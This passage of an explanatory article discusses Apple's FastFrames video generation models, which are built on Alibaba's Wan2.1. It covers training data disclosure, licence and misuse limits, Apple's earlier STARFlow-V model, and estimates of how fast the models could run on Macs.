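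No independent measurement of speed or quality had been confirmed by 9 December 2026, three weeks after the release. The press reports repeat Apple's figures, and IT之家 points readers without suitable hardware to Apple's own sample clips. Those readers could also try the community demo hosted on Hugging Face by a user called akhaliq. It may let them test their own prompts, but response time is hard to measure well through a web page.

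Apple's Hugging Face page for FastFrames-L shows 460 likes, but people can like a model without running it, and download figures for FastFrames-L are unconfirmed. Wan2.1-14B's own page shows 99,976 downloads in a single month. Both counts are undated.

### Training data and misuse

Apple's model card has sections on installation, timing, the LingBot demo, video generation, VBench, training, citation and the licence. It has no headings for training data, misuse, content filtering or watermarking. It is unconfirmed whether the paper discusses these four subjects, or whether the software blocks any prompts or marks its videos as generated.

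Most of FastFrames-L's ability to depict how things look and move comes from Alibaba's training data, which Alibaba describes only briefly. According to Wan-AI's card, the team removed duplicates and poor material from a large collection of images and videos in four steps, but the card gives no sources. The European Open Source AI Index (2026), which compares how much developers disclose about their models, found no datasheet (a document describing the training data) for the Wan family and little information about training. Its entry cites the card for the later Wan2.2. A permissive licence therefore doesn't guarantee openness about data. Apple could hardly document the collection either, since it may never have seen it.

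Apple may have used very little real video of its own. The last stage of a method like Self Forcing trains the student model on clips it generates itself, so it requires prompts but no footage. That would make Apple's part of the data easy to describe. FastVideo, a project that develops faster video models, identifies the dataset used for one of its distilled Wan models, and the dataset's title suggests it contains about 600,000 synthetic clips.

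On misuse, Apple's standard licence requires only that users obey the law and accept the risks of whatever they generate. Wan-AI's card is more specific and prohibits sharing content that harms people, spreads misinformation or targets vulnerable groups. Neither text can physically stop someone who runs the weights on their own machine. A filter or watermark in the surrounding program would deter casual misuse, but a determined user could edit the program to remove it.

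Somebody making a convincing fake probably wouldn't choose FastFrames-L first, since its clips are silent and 480p, and better generators are available. Speed matters more in a live deception, such as a false face on a video call, but that requires a model that can follow a person's voice and expressions, which FastFrames-L can't do. However, Apple has shown that its acceleration also works on models with other controls, so the release could reasonably have discussed live misuse.

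### Apple's own video model

Apple had built its own video generator a year earlier. *STARFlow-V* (Gu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that makes 480p video at 16 frames per second. The model has 7 billion parameters, and Apple trained it on 70 million pairs of videos and descriptions, among other data, according to heise online's *Apple takes a different approach to video AI*.

STARFlow-V is a normalizing flow, a model that learns a reversible transformation between real videos and random noise and can calculate exactly how probable a video is. To generate a video, it draws new noise and runs the transformation backwards, without going through a series of noise levels as a diffusion model does.

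In practice, the reverse transformation has its own sequence of steps, which slows generation. STARFlow-V works through each frame patch by patch, with each patch depending on the ones before it, so Apple's researchers had to find a way to compute many patches at once to make the speed practical. The output is also slightly noisy, and the small extra network that cleans it up needs the next frame, which delays every frame by one step. The Decoder reported that the researchers next planned to work on faster calculation and smaller versions.

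FastFrames delivers both, but Apple built it by adapting another company's diffusion model rather than accelerating STARFlow-V. Quality is one plausible reason, since Gu and colleagues list a VBench total of 83.69 for Wan2.1, about 4 points above STARFlow-V. Methods for distilling Wan into a fast autoregressive model were also already public. Apple's reasons are unconfirmed.

Both projects build on Alibaba's work. For STARFlow-V, Apple trained the generator itself but used the pretrained compression network from Alibaba's Wan to convert between pixels and latents. For FastFrames-L, Apple took the generator from Alibaba as well and trained a new decoder. The release is good evidence that Apple's researchers can speed up a video model, but much weaker evidence that they could train a competitive one from scratch.

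### Running it on a Mac

Apple's instructions for FastFrames-L are for Linux and Nvidia hardware, so the model doesn't run on Apple's own computers as released, though the Hugging Face page for Alibaba's original model includes a setting for Apple devices. Apple's researchers name on-device use as a future goal. When Apple presented FastVLM, an earlier model that answers questions about images, it gave privacy as a reason for running such models on the user's device. These are research aims, and no Apple product is confirmed to use FastFrames.

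Other developers have already put a Wan model of the same size on Macs. FastVideo's *FastMetal-14B-QAD* generates 77 frames at 832 by 448 pixels in three denoising steps. It needs a Mac with at least 24 GB of memory, though FastVideo recommends 36 GB.

FastMetal fits because its developers stored each weight as an 8-bit whole number. For every group of 64 weights, the program also stores a scale s and an offset b, and recovers each weight w from its whole number q:

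w ≈ s·q + b

If the scale and offset take 16 bits each, they add half a bit per weight, for a total of 8.5 bits. Fourteen billion weights then take up 14.9 GB, consistent with FastVideo's figure of 15 GB. Rounding the weights after training can damage the picture, so FastVideo rounded them during training, on clusters of Nvidia GB200s, so that the model learned to work with the rounded values.

FastVideo gives no measured speed, so this is a rough estimate. The clip has 20 latent frames of 1,456 patches each, so three passes of a 14-billion-parameter network take about 2,450 trillion operations, not counting attention and decoding. At an assumed 30 trillion operations per second, a Mac would need about 82 seconds for those operations, to make a clip that lasts less than five seconds. That is useful for somebody who wants to make clips privately on a laptop, but much too slow for interactive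 use.

FastFrames-L would be faster on the same Mac because it performs two passes per latent frame instead of three, but it would still need 2.9 seconds to produce four visible frames. A faster processor alone would not meet Apple's 50-millisecond target, because each pass has to read all the weights from memory. The M4 Max, a high-end Apple laptop chip from 2024, reads 546 GB per second, so reading 15 GB of weights twice would take 55 milliseconds. FastFrames-L would also need more memory than FastMetal if it kept a cache of past frames, even with its weights compressed in the same way.

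FastFrames-S is more realistic to run on a Mac. Its two passes take about 8 trillion operations, or 0.27 seconds on the assumed Mac. That would give about 15 frames per second, not counting attention and decoding, and a response more than five times slower than Apple's target. A Mac about six times as fast might meet the target if attention and decoding took little time. Phones are further from being able to run it, since FastVideo recommends at least 16 GB of memory even for its 1.3-billion-parameter Mac model.
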